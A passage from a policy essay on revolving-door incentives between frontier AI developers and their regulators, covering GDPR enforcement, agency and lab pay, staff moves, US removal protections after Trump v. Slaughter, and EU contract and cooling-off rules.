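The staff of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) grew by half in three years while its fines fell. Total fines depend on a few decisions, so the drop doesn't mean that extra staff made the DPC more lenient. LinkedIn and Meta alone accounted for 87% of the 2024 total, according to Irish Legal News' *Data Protection Commission imposed €652m in fines last year* (2025).

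A shortage of staff explains slow investigations and cases that never begin better than it explains the low draft fines. The DPC had finished investigating WhatsApp when it proposed a fine of €30–50 million, and proposing €225 million would have taken no more work. A better-staffed office might have built a stronger file and felt safer asking for more, but the other authorities thought the existing file justified a higher fine.

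Technical skill is harder to judge from headcounts. In 2025 the DPC advertised for "regulatory technologists" as well as lawyers. Its pay budget was €19.4 million, or roughly €71,000 per employee.

### The companies' weight in the Irish economy

According to McGarr, other European governments and authorities commonly believe that Ireland regulates lightly because technology companies matter so much to its economy. Such a motive would be consistent with the leniency of American state bank examiners where unemployment was high, and would explain why the Irish drafts were low for Meta in particular. It also fits the government's choice of commissioner.

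However, the same government paid for the extra staff, which would be odd if it wanted to keep the authority weak. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because companies choose where to put their European headquarters. Taxes and language probably mattered most, but a company that expected a gentle regulator had one more reason to pick Dublin. A better test would include other small countries that host a large technology company, such as Luxembourg, where Amazon has its European headquarters.

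### Two authorities doing different jobs

The two authorities also have different tasks. When the DPC decides a case against Meta, it rules for the whole EU on a practice that may earn the company billions, and it knows Meta will appeal. This encourages caution, because a modest fine on a narrow finding is easier to defend. The Garante became known for emergency cases and cases against newcomers with no lead authority, in which it could act within days and only for Italy. If the officials swapped jobs, the Italians might well become slower and more careful.

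Fear of criticism could also produce the Irish pattern. In the 2010s, a DPC official who proposed a harsh fine could expect a lawsuit, while hardly anyone would notice a mild one. The Board changed that by publishing its corrections, which made mild drafts embarrassing. Officials who mainly wanted to avoid blame should then have become tougher, and the undisputed €530 million fine on TikTok fits this. But one case can't show that fear of criticism was the cause, especially as the DPC had also replaced its single commissioner with several.

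### What the comparison reveals about careers

Ireland's authority was lenient when it wrote the four drafts, even though it had no revolving door at the top. A ban on commissioners taking industry jobs would therefore probably not have raised the fines.

There is much less evidence about the staff who investigate. In 2022, 45 people left the DPC, nearly a quarter of its workforce, and the annual report doesn't give their destinations. By 2025 the departure rate had fallen to about 8%. Any who joined technology companies or their law firms may have been gentler or tougher than their colleagues before they left, as in the American studies.

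The gap between the draft fine and the final fine is a rare direct measure of leniency. A researcher could test for a link between that gap and the later employers of the officials who worked on each draft. There have been few disputed cases, so the results would be rough.

The comparison is even less informative for Italy. A quick ban after press reports, followed by an order for a national media campaign, is what one would expect both from officials who want attention and from officials who think the public should know how a new product uses its data. Parliament elects the board members for a single seven-year term, so they can't be seeking reappointment, though they may well have other jobs in mind.

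### New deadlines from 2027

In November 2025 the EU agreed a regulation to speed up cross-border GDPR cases, which applies from April 2027. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. It will also have to send the other authorities an early summary of the main issues, so that they can argue about the scope of an investigation before the work is done. That should prevent some disputes like the one the DPC lost in January 2025.

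The deadlines will make delays visible, as they did for American drug reviews, and a slow lead authority will find it harder to blame complexity. Officials may also settle for narrow findings to finish in time. The regulation leaves appointments to national governments and doesn't shorten appeals. In Ireland, the DPC will still have to wait for a court before it can collect a fine.

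## How the job market for AI expertise changes the incentives

Most of the officials in the American studies were lawyers, accountants or economists, and those who left government often went to firms that advise regulated companies. Engineers who test frontier models for a government have few such firms to join. Their most likely private employer is an AI developer, which has more to gain from a lenient official than a law firm does.

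The job market for AI expertise has changed lawyers' prospects less than those of technical staff. Someone in the California attorney general's office who handles a case under SB 53 can still go to a law firm afterwards, so the research on SEC lawyers and federal prosecutors is a fair guide to that person's motives. It is a poorer guide to the motives of the AI Office's technical staff, who will judge whether a developer tested its model properly.

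### Pay at agencies and at labs

In autumn 2025 the AI Office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector.

The UK's AI Security Institute expected to make most offers between £65,000 and £145,000 for the job in *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, an advert that closed in September 2026. Nearly half of the top figure is a special technical allowance. CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST, offered a research scientist $120,579 to $195,200 in NIST's December 2025 notice, *Apply on USAJobs*.

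Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) advertises $350,000 to $500,000 for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. A similar job at Anthropic paid $315,000 to $340,000, plus shares. At OpenAI, many salaries start above $200,000, and shares added an average of $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026).

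| Employer | Advertised salary | On top of salary |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | $55,000–120,000 | Low tax |
| UK AI Security Institute | £65,000–145,000 (about $88,000–196,000) | Employer pays 29% of base salary into a pension |
| CAISI | $120,579–195,200 | Federal benefits |
| Anthropic | $350,000–500,000 | Shares |
| OpenAI | From just over $200,000 in many roles | Shares, averaging $1.5 million in 2025 |

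The low tax on AI Office salaries doesn't close the pay gap. If AI Office staff paid no tax and an Anthropic researcher paid 40% on a $350,000 salary, the researcher would still keep $210,000, while a staff member in Brussels would keep at most $120,000.

A few star researchers probably raise OpenAI's average a lot, and a policy specialist or model tester would get less. Even so, Gold, in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, puts CAISI's funding at less than $15 million a year, which is about what ten average OpenAI employees received in shares.

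Large pay gaps between government and industry aren't new. Equity partners at top American law firms earn about ten times as much as experienced federal prosecutors, yet Miller and Curry found only a moderate difference in leniency. But equity partners are a small senior group, whereas OpenAI's average pay covers about 4,000 people, and a tester in their twenties can expect a large rise as soon as they move to a lab.

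### Few employers, and shares in them

A lawyer who antagonises one law firm has plenty of others to apply to. Suppose there are 50 firms, each with an independent 1% chance of offering an official a job. The chance of at least one offer is 39.5%, and offending one firm lowers it to 38.9%. Now suppose there are five labs, each with an independent 10% chance. The chance of at least one offer is about the same, at 41%, but offending one lab lowers it to 34%. With an extra $265,000 a year at stake, offending one lab costs the official about $17,000 a year in expected pay, compared with $1,600 for offending one of the 50 firms.

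An official who offends one lab may lose job prospects at others too, because researchers often move between labs and take their opinions of people with them. Competitors may instead be quite happy to hire the person who exposed a lab's weak safety tests. The small number of employers therefore makes favouritism towards one company more likely, but it doesn't necessarily lead officials to go easy on the whole industry.

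Shares create a different problem, mainly for people who move from a lab to an agency. An official who still held $3 million of a developer's shares would lose $150,000, nearly a year's pay at CAISI, if an enforcement decision cut the company's value by 5%. CAISI's research staff must disclose their finances confidentially every year, according to a NIST job notice, and American law generally bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own investments. Selling the shares first would avoid this conflict, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell. Selling may soon get easier at Anthropic, which applied to list its shares in October 2026 (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

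An official who hopes to join a lab has no shares to protect. If the company later promises the official $500,000 in shares, a fine that has already lowered the share price will increase the number of shares the official receives. The official might gain from a lenient rule that raises the price after the shares are granted, but only if investors hadn't already accounted for the rule. The motive to raise the share price is probably weaker than the desire for the job.

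### What officials think labs reward

Whether high lab pay makes an official lenient depends on what the official thinks will lead to an offer. Take a CAISI scientist on $160,000 who could earn $425,000 at Anthropic, the middle of its advertised range. The yearly gap G is $265,000. Let s be the chance of an offer for someone with a reputation for being soft, and t the chance for someone with a reputation for being hostile. Each reputation also has a yearly cost. Softness, C_s, may cost the official promotion or a later job at a non-profit, while hostility, C_t, may mean that engineers at the labs stop volunteering information. An official who thinks only of money and career will be soft when

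(s − t) × G > C_s − C_t

Suppose a soft reputation costs the equivalent of $20,000 a year and a hostile one $10,000. The chances in the table are invented. The last column adds $500,000 a year in shares, which is a third of the average at OpenAI.

| What the official thinks labs want | s | t | Yearly gain from being soft, salary only | Yearly gain from being soft, with shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
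| Friendly officials | 30% | 10% | $43,000 | $143,000 |
| No preference | 20% | 20% | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Officials who find serious problems | 15% | 30% | −$49,750 | −$124,750 |

Higher pay strengthens the incentive in whichever direction it already points. With salary alone, an official gains financially from being soft if it raises the chance of an offer by at least about four percentage points. When the shares are included, an increase of little more than one point is enough. An official may therefore act on a rumour about what a lab likes, even if the rumour is false.

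People within a lab probably differ over which officials they want to hire. A safety team hiring someone to find dangerous behaviour in models should want the tester who has found the most. A government-affairs team may care more about whom a candidate knows. The leaders of a company facing a fine might not want either team to hire the official responsible. Many lab employees also want stronger oversight. Gold reports that by August 2026, more than 1,300 top staff at the major technology companies had signed a letter asking the government for tools to slow AI development, with support from the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic.

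Labs may also reward testing and enforcement differently. A tester who finds a flaw before release can save the company from an embarrassing failure, while an investigator who uses the same flaw to prove a violation costs it money. CAISI and the UK institute mostly do testing and the AI Office now does both, so the labs' treatment of former CAISI staff could be a poor guide to how they will treat former AI Office investigators.

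### Specialists who want to work on safety

Officials care about more than money, and that matters more than usual in this field. "You have to be a missionary to do this job," one AI policy expert told CNN about leading CAISI. People who take a large pay cut to test models for a government presumably value the work.

Suppose the scientist in the example thinks public service is worth giving up $300,000 a year. A lab job that pays $265,000 more won't tempt them, so the chance of an offer has no effect on how they treat the lab. It would have an effect if the offer included the shares. But a sense of mission doesn't always keep people in government, because many safety researchers think they can do the most good inside a lab. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to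 Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025) discusses the case for and against safety-focused people working at such companies. A regulator who thinks they could do the most good at a lab has a reason to stay on good terms with it even if it pays no more than the government.

Non-profit evaluators offer a third option. METR, for example, measures how well frontier models can carry out long tasks without help. Unlike SEC lawyers, who rarely join the firms that sue companies for shareholders, model testers can move to an employer that clearly prefers toughness. An official who hopes to make that move has more reason to worry about looking soft.

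The labs still have influence over these organisations, which need access to unreleased models. Outside the EU's formal procedures, the developer usually decides who gets that access, so an evaluator that every lab distrusts can't do much of its job. The relationship may also become closer. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic is willing to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, even if its competitors don't. These evaluators would learn more than they could from documents, but they would also work every day alongside possible future colleagues.

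Government posts, by contrast, are hard to get. CAISI had about 30 staff in August 2026. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, a page updated at the end of September under the unit's new name, lists six teams, none of which is hiring. CAISI also takes guest researchers and works with non-profits, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. But an American specialist who leaves government for a lab today may not be able to come back, and one who stays may have only a temporary post.

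### People who have moved

Nobody seems to have published a full count of staff moves between frontier developers and the agencies that test or police them. The best-documented cases involve six people.

| Person | Earlier at | Later at |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | DeepMind | UK AI Security Institute |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute |
| Simon Möller | Google | AI Office |
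| Collin Burns | Anthropic | CAISI, for four days |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | US AI Safety Institute, renamed CAISI in 2025 |
| Paul Christiano | CAISI | OpenAI's non-profit board |
| Elizabeth Kelly | US AI Safety Institute | Anthropic |

The table lists five moves towards government and two towards the labs, but the ratio means little because agencies like to announce recruits from famous companies, while a junior tester who leaves for a lab may only update a LinkedIn page. More importantly, nobody in the table went from a body that can penalise developers to a developer, so it provides no evidence of how officials with that power behave when they hope for a job at one.

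Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute. Under her, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported when she left in February 2025. She is now Head of Beneficial Deployments at Anthropic, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. The agreement gave the government access it had no right to demand, which weighs against any suspicion a critic might have that she favored her future employer. She also had good reason to look for another job, since the previous administration had created the new institute and the presidency had changed hands about two weeks before she left.

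Christiano's career is more unusual. He led alignment research at OpenAI and later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced his appointment in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* still listed him in that role in July 2026, and CNN described him as a former adviser in August. On 9 September he announced he was joining OpenAI's non-profit board and its safety committee. If those descriptions were accurate, he had been out of government for at most about two months by then.

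OpenAI gave Christiano a seat on its board although he is a severe critic of the AI industry. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he writes that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and he puts that risk at 15% over the next three years. In November he was arguing that labs should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). His appointment may look like a textbook conflict of interest, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that labs only want friendly officials. However, it is only one case, it concerns an overseer instead of an employee, and a company may appoint a critic partly to look responsible.

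Labs also hire from government for reasons unrelated to regulation. They have recruited people from American intelligence agencies for their skills in protecting against foreign spies, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Anthropic appointed at least two former Trump administration officials in 2026, one of them to its board, according to the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社) in *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026). Former political appointees probably bring connections as well as skills.

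Agencies also compete with each other for staff. Friederike Grosse-Holz moved from the UK institute to the AI Office, and at least two AI Office staff went the other way in 2025, according to Transformer. The UK institute can't issue fines but pays better, so the AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules, can lose staff even when no lab is hiring.

### Conflict of interest or the only source of competence

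Matt Clifford wrote the British government's plan for AI and chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds high-risk research. In September 2026 he joined Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to keep the ARIA post, and a government department had reviewed the overlap and approved safeguards. Five days after he started, he announced that he was leaving ARIA so that his new job wouldn't become a distraction. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) cites a Guardian report that senior members of parliament had forced him out. ARIA doesn't regulate anyone, so the case is weak evidence about enforcement, but it does show that parliament may object to arrangements that officials have approved.

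People who defend such moves say there is hardly anyone else to hire. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, told Transformer that designing good rules takes people who understand how companies train and release models. NIST advertised a CAISI post under special hiring powers for jobs with a "severe shortage of candidates". The AI Office can recruit only EU citizens, and Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface called the pool of European AI talent very small. The office's hiring process takes months, and some applicants accept other jobs in the meantime.

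The shortage of AI experts supports the case for hiring from labs, but it also makes conflicts of interest harder to manage. A manager who suspects that a tester is being gentle with a possible employer may have no one else to assign. Suppose an agency has six testers, two from each of three labs. If it keeps them from testing their former employers, it still has four testers for each lab. But if any of the labs might hire any of the testers, keeping them from testing possible future employers would leave no one. An agency can therefore avoid most conflicts from past jobs by reassigning testers, but it needs another way to handle conflicts from future ones.

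Banning regulators from hiring lab staff would probably do more harm than good at this stage, because an office without people who have trained large models would have to accept more of what developers tell it. Loyalty is still a serious concern. Like the SEC reviewers who went easier on their old accounting firms, a former Google engineer might be less critical of Google, perhaps because its way of testing seems normal.

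### Which findings should carry over

The finding about loyalty should apply well to AI regulators, since it depends on habits and friendships that people in any technical field can have. The evidence from state bank examiners should also apply well. Examiners tended to be more lenient where their agencies were short of money and skilled staff, and those shortages are at least as bad among AI regulators.

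The patent study is the most worrying precedent for technical staff, because a tester who advises closing a compliance dialogue could favour a future employer as quietly as the patent examiners did. But the AI Office will have only a few important files, each read by several people, so the effect could be smaller there, except in informal talks that leave few written records.

deHaan and colleagues' finding that future defence lawyers were tougher should hold for AI Office and state lawyers who plan to join law firms. It shouldn't be stretched to engineers. A defence firm can admire an opponent who never cost it a penny, but a lab that hires its own investigator has paid for that person's toughness. The few studies of officials who went directly to regulated companies are another reason for caution.

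The theory of "regulatory schooling", that people join an agency to learn the rules and then sell that knowledge, probably applies to only some of the AI Office's staff. Someone who came from Google already knows how labs work, but at the AI Office they learn how the Commission decides which cases to pursue. That knowledge became much more valuable when enforcement began in August 2026. If the theory is right, more staff should leave for labs in the next few years, and those who worked on difficult cases should get the best offers.

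Repeating the American studies won't settle the matter, because there will be too few cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one Miller and Curry found among prosecutors, a researcher would need about 700 cases in each group. The AI Office may not have that many even after decades.

Agencies could find out sooner whether ties to a developer bias testers by having two testers judge the same evidence separately, one with past or likely ties to the developer and one without. If the testers with ties were regularly more lenient, even a few dozen comparisons would be good evidence of bias. Agencies would also need to record who worked on each case, including cases they closed without a penalty, and where those people went next. Researchers could then check whether officials treated their later employers differently from other labs.

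To find out whether labs prefer strict or lenient officials, researchers could also show the labs' hiring managers descriptions of invented officials who differ only in how strictly they had enforced the rules, and ask whom they would interview. The managers might not answer honestly, so researchers would need to check their answers against the officials whom the labs later hire.

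## Tenure, dismissal and limits on later employment

Though legislators can't do much about what Anthropic or OpenAI pay, they can decide how long regulators serve, who can dismiss them and which jobs they may take next. These rules have drawbacks, usually fewer recruits, less experienced officials or less voter control over regulators.

### Protection from dismissal

Many independent agencies have a board whose members serve fixed terms. The terms are often staggered to end in different years, so that one president can't replace everyone at once. A for-cause removal rule allows a member's early dismissal only for a reason listed in the law, such as neglect of duty or misconduct.

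An official whom a politician can dismiss at any time has to consider which companies the politician likes. The official may act like the captured agency in the first section when overseeing a lab the politician favours, and like the overreaching agency when overseeing one the politician doesn't. Both labs would then have less reason to comply than under a sound agency.

Protecting regulators from dismissal may leave voters stuck with an official who is incompetent or whose views they have rejected. It also protects an agency's direction less than one might expect. The FTC has five commissioners with seven-year terms, so on average almost three terms (5 × 4/7) expire during a four-year presidency, and a president can usually get a majority by waiting.

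When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. He named a new chair on his first day, and Lina Khan, the previous chair, gave up her seat a few weeks later, as former chairs customarily do. That left two commissioners from each party, so Trump could have gained a Republican majority by filling the empty seat with the Senate's consent. In March he fired the two remaining Democrats anyway. He didn't accuse them of neglect or misconduct, but told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The ABA Journal describes the dismissals as part of a broader effort to replace perceived liberals at independent agencies with loyalists.

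For-cause removal protection would therefore have kept two Democratic commissioners at the FTC who could see the files and publish a dissent when the majority dropped a case, though it would not have kept the agency under Democratic control. A developer hoping for a quiet favour would have had to consider that they might make it public.

### The Supreme Court's ruling

One of the two, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the FTC's for-cause rule is unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president and that officials who enforce the law use that power, so the president must be able to dismiss them at will. He relied heavily on the first Congress, which in 1789 set up the first government departments on the understanding that the president could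 remove their heads.

The ruling ended a 91-year-old exception. *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) had held that Congress could protect FTC commissioners from dismissal because their work was mostly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Roberts thought this had never made much sense. He listed three FTC functions that are plainly executive: making binding rules, deciding cases against companies in its own proceedings, and suing in federal court.

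Roberts also made a practical argument, which is more relevant here than the history. He argued that if the president controls enforcement, voters know whom to blame when it goes wrong. He added that agencies protected from the president are still subject to politics, because they become more dependent on Congress. Weingast and Moran's account of the FTC following its Senate subcommittee supports this. But a compliant developer should worry more about presidential influence, because a president can dismiss an official by email, while a subcommittee has to work through budgets and hearings, which are slow and fairly public.

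Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the historical record is much more mixed, and that Congress had relied on the old rule for over a century when it designed agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that she and Justice Neil Gorsuch, who was in the majority, partly agree that Congress might never have given these agencies so much power if it had known the president would control them. Gorsuch thought Congress would find it hard to take the power back, since a president would probably veto the attempt.

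### What Congress could still give an AI regulator

After *Slaughter*, Congress almost certainly can't give dismissal protection to the head of a federal agency that fines AI developers. The Court left some other possibilities open.

The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, is an exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld its governors' protections because of the bank's unusual history. Ballotpedia reports that the vote was 5–4 and that the ruling left in place a court order keeping Lisa Cook, a governor Trump had tried to remove, in her post until her lawsuit ends. Roberts wrote that lifting the order would turn her protection into "little more than at-will employment". A rule requiring cause for dismissal gives officials little protection if the president can assert a cause and remove them before a court reviews it. An AI agency couldn't use this exception because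 it would have no predecessor in the 1790s.

Offices that only investigate and inform look more promising. The U.S. Supreme Court contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which an office may be able to exercise on behalf of Congress. The Comptroller General, who audits the government for Congress, already holds such an office. The term is 15 years, and the president can't end it early. Congress could probably set up a similar office to test frontier models and publish what it finds, leaving penalties to officials whom the president controls. Those officials could still ignore a violation, but the public would be able to see that they had.

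Protection from dismissal would probably survive at an office that tests models with developers' permission. It may not survive at one that can force a developer to hand over a model, because the Court also said that an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties. Two bodies would also compete for the same few engineers.

The ruling also didn't settle whether Congress can protect officials below the agency head from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Court has twice let Congress limit the removal of certain "inferior officers" appointed by a department head, but that *Slaughter* puts those precedents in doubt. The ruling may also affect the ordinary civil service. If a president could dismiss the scientist who wrote an unwelcome test report, protecting the head of the agency would not have helped much.

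Another option is to control how an agency decides instead of who works there. Congress could require a quorum, or a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party. These rules would make well-founded cases as hard to bring as politically motivated ones. To guard against leniency, Congress would also have to require the same supermajority to close a case that the staff wanted to pursue. Even then, the president could dismiss the minority members and leave their seats empty. If the board needed a quorum of four, firing two members would stop its work, which would benefit any developer under investigation.

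### CAISI's leadership in 2026

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, lost two directors in 2026. In April the department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. He was out after four days. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the department's account, which is that Burns was still completing the hiring process when officials decided to choose someone else. They picked Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

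The timing fits the harsher version. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared the company a "supply chain risk". There was also a legitimate reason to hesitate over Burns, because CAISI had testing agreements with five developers and he had worked for two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI. A director who recused himself from everything involving those two companies would have missed much of the unit's most important work. But his work history was already known, and officials should have considered this problem before offering him the job.

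Fall resigned as director of CAISI in July, three months after taking over (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Stanciuc writes in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026) that Fall left at a delicate moment for federal AI policy. Arvind Raman, who already ran CAISI's parent institute, NIST, became acting director as well (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

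CAISI had also stopped publishing its evaluations. In a June letter, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, cited a Wall Street Journal report that the unit had been ordered to stop, and asked the White House to let it publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The order may have had a security motive. A week before the Journal's report, Trump had told the Treasury and two security agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and publishing such measurements could help an attacker.

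The order looks much more like political control than like capture, because it is hard to see it as a favour to American developers. Budd's letter mentions that CAISI had published research on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor. OpenAI was asking for CAISI to get more money and support, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

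According to two anonymous former officials cited in the same story, CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House will tone down the unit's findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it influence and funding, and both could happen.

CAISI can't penalise anyone, so what happened to Burns and Fall didn't let a violator escape a fine. It does affect what people expect of the next regulator. A good scientist will consider it before taking the job, and a developer deciding how much to spend on compliance will wonder whether the official asking for it will still be in office in a few months.

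### Who chooses the regulator

The next regulator might well sit in the same department. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official, whereas the department's other under secretaries need presidential nomination and Senate confirmation. The new under secretary would have considerable power, including writing the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, receiving their incident reports and licensing the private organisations that verify their work.

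The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, mentions no fixed term for the under secretary, no protection from dismissal and no limit on later jobs. The bill does more to keep private verifiers independent. They would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding, and they could lose their licence if their independence were compromised. Congress's auditors would report on their independence every year. It seems odd to protect the verifiers' independence more carefully than that of the under secretary who licenses them.

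Senate confirmation would help at the appointment stage. A nominee would have to answer questions in public about past employers, shares and plans, and a president who expected a fight might choose someone less partisan. But confirmation takes time and would not prevent a later dismissal. A department can also avoid it by leaving an acting official in charge, as CAISI's recent history suggests.

One argument for letting the secretary choose is that the precedents allowing some protection from dismissal concern inferior officers whom a department head or a court appoints. A Senate-confirmed head who reports to the president could not use them. But the Congressional Research Service describes the exception as covering officers with limited duties and no policymaking authority, and an under secretary who writes rules for the whole industry would be a poor fit.

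The bill gives the strongest power to the Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, who could suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. These are good protections against overreach, but they don't help if the Secretary prefers to do nothing. A private verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it within 72 hours, so there would at least be a record of what the Secretary knew.

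The best safeguard against a compliant federal official may be the bill's penalty provision, which would let the US Attorney General and any state attorney general who opts in seek up to $1 million per violation per day. A president can't dismiss state attorneys general. But they would be enforcing federal requirements, because the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in these areas. If an under secretary wrote weak minimum requirements for safety frameworks, even an energetic state attorney general would have less to enforce.

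Two rival proposals, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, would also put a regulator in the Commerce Department, Transformer reported in December 2026. Whatever their rules on appointment, *Slaughter* suggests that the president could dismiss any top official who made binding rules or blocked models. This matters most under the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. An official could then hurt a lab just by delaying approval, without having to build and defend a case as they would under the other laws.

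### One-year contracts in Brussels

At the European Commission, which *Slaughter* does not affect, job security depends on employment contracts. The Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for about 40 enforcement posts in 2027. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six years. The formal category is "contract staff for auxiliary tasks", although the tasks include testing models and investigating possible violations.

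Suppose a case takes four years from opening to decision, and the developer then spends four more in court. A technology specialist who starts with the case on a one-year contract needs three renewals to see the decision. If each renewal has a 90% chance, the specialist has a 73% chance (0.9³) of staying that long, ignoring the chance of leaving for a better offer. If the chances are independent across a team of six such specialists, the chance that all six stay until the decision is about 15%. None of them could stay for the full eight years, because of the six-year limit. A colleague who had already served more than two years when the case opened would have to leave before the decision.

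A specialist on a yearly contract is in a weak position to take on a company with patient lawyers. The specialist will get some credit for opening a case but almost none for building one that survives an appeal. Young FTC lawyers in the 1970s similarly preferred cases they could finish. Each year, managers can also decline to renew the contract of someone who presses an unwelcome case, and they wouldn't need to give a reason that a court could test. Short terms had a similar effect on American utility commissioners.

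The limit also means that everyone on these contracts will eventually be looking for another job. Their inside knowledge is most valuable to a developer in the sixth year, just when they have to leave. The office would lose at least a sixth of these staff each year on average, or all 40 at about the same time in 2033 if it hired them together and they all stayed the full six years.

Short contracts have advantages. Technical knowledge goes out of date quickly, and some researchers would take a few years' leave from industry but not a career in the civil service. The office can also let people go if they turn out to be bad at the work. Uncertain funding is another reason to be cautious about offering longer contracts. The European Commission makes the posts subject to its 2027 budget and the EU's 2028–2034 budget, and neither was settled when it published the call.

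The Commission could keep most of these advantages with a one-year trial followed by a single five-year contract. The specialist would then need only one renewal, and the chance of still being in the job when the decision is made would rise from 73% to 90%. In long cases, permanent officials could take over the files if at least one of them had worked on the technical evidence from the start.

### Bans on later jobs

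Cooling-off periods are the most popular answer to the revolving door. American federal law has several, but they mostly restrict what former officials may do, not whom they may work for. Senior officials may not lobby their old department for a year after leaving. Former officials of any rank may never represent a company in a specific case they worked on in government.

The one-year rule applies above a certain salary, which was about $195,000 in 2025. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao found federal employees clustering below this threshold, which also shows how easily people can avoid a rule with a fixed cutoff. The highest salary CAISI advertised for research scientists was almost exactly the same, so the rule would cover few if any of its testers. Covering them would make little difference, because a scientist who leaves to test models inside a lab has no need to lobby anyone.

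Bank supervision has a stricter but narrower rule. Under a 2004 law, a senior examiner who has been responsible for a particular bank may not work for that bank for a year after leaving the regulator, but may join any other bank. Congress passed the law after the examiner in charge of Riggs Bank, in Washington, took a senior job there.

Making an official wait a year before taking a job at a lab does little to reduce the temptation to be lenient. In the earlier example of the implied job offer, leniency brought the official an expected gain of $100,000 (five percentage points more chance of a job worth an extra $2 million) at an expected cost of $20,000. Suppose a ban delays the job by a year, and a year at the lab is worth $265,000 more than the alternative, as in the last section. The job is then worth an extra $1.735 million, and the expected gain from leniency falls only to about $87,000.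 The ban would have to last just over six years to reduce the gain to the $20,000 expected cost.

This probably understates the effect a short ban can have. A lab may be less inclined to reward a favour after a year, when the managers who benefited have left and the former official's knowledge is out of date. But the ban would change the official's decision only if it removed most of the chance of a reward.

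A ban on joining a lab after leaving the agency would put off recruits. Suppose a researcher plans to spend three years at an agency on $160,000 and then join a lab on $425,000. A one-year ban costs this person $265,000 if they can find another job at $160,000 in the meantime. Spread over three years of service, that is about $88,000 a year, more than half of the government salary. An agency could pay people not to work during the ban, but it would have to pay this researcher $425,000 to make up the whole loss.

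A ban on joining only the lab that an official oversaw costs the official much less than a ban on joining any lab. In the last section's example of five labs, a one-year ban costs about $17,000 in expected pay if it covers one lab and $109,000 if it covers all five. The narrow ban still rules out the job that creates the most direct conflict. But it saves nothing for an official who has overseen all five labs, and in a small agency that could be nearly everyone.

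The EU's rules are more flexible. Under Article 16 of its Staff Regulations, former officials must tell their institution about any new job they take within two years of leaving. If the job is related to their work during their last three years and could conflict with the institution's interests, the institution can forbid it or attach conditions. This lets the Commission restrict an investigator more than a paralegal. But it relies on managers to refuse, and a manager who hopes to move to industry may not want to set a precedent for refusing.

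Lawyers and technical staff probably need different rules. SEC lawyers who went on to specialist defence firms were tougher than their colleagues, so banning such moves might weaken enforcement. For lawyers, it seems enough to prohibit switching sides in the same case. It is more worrying when an engineer joins the lab whose model they tested, and a one-year ban on that move would be reasonable. The ban may not change much, since the commissioners Leaver studied could be lenient without any prospect of an industry job.

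### Shares and recusal

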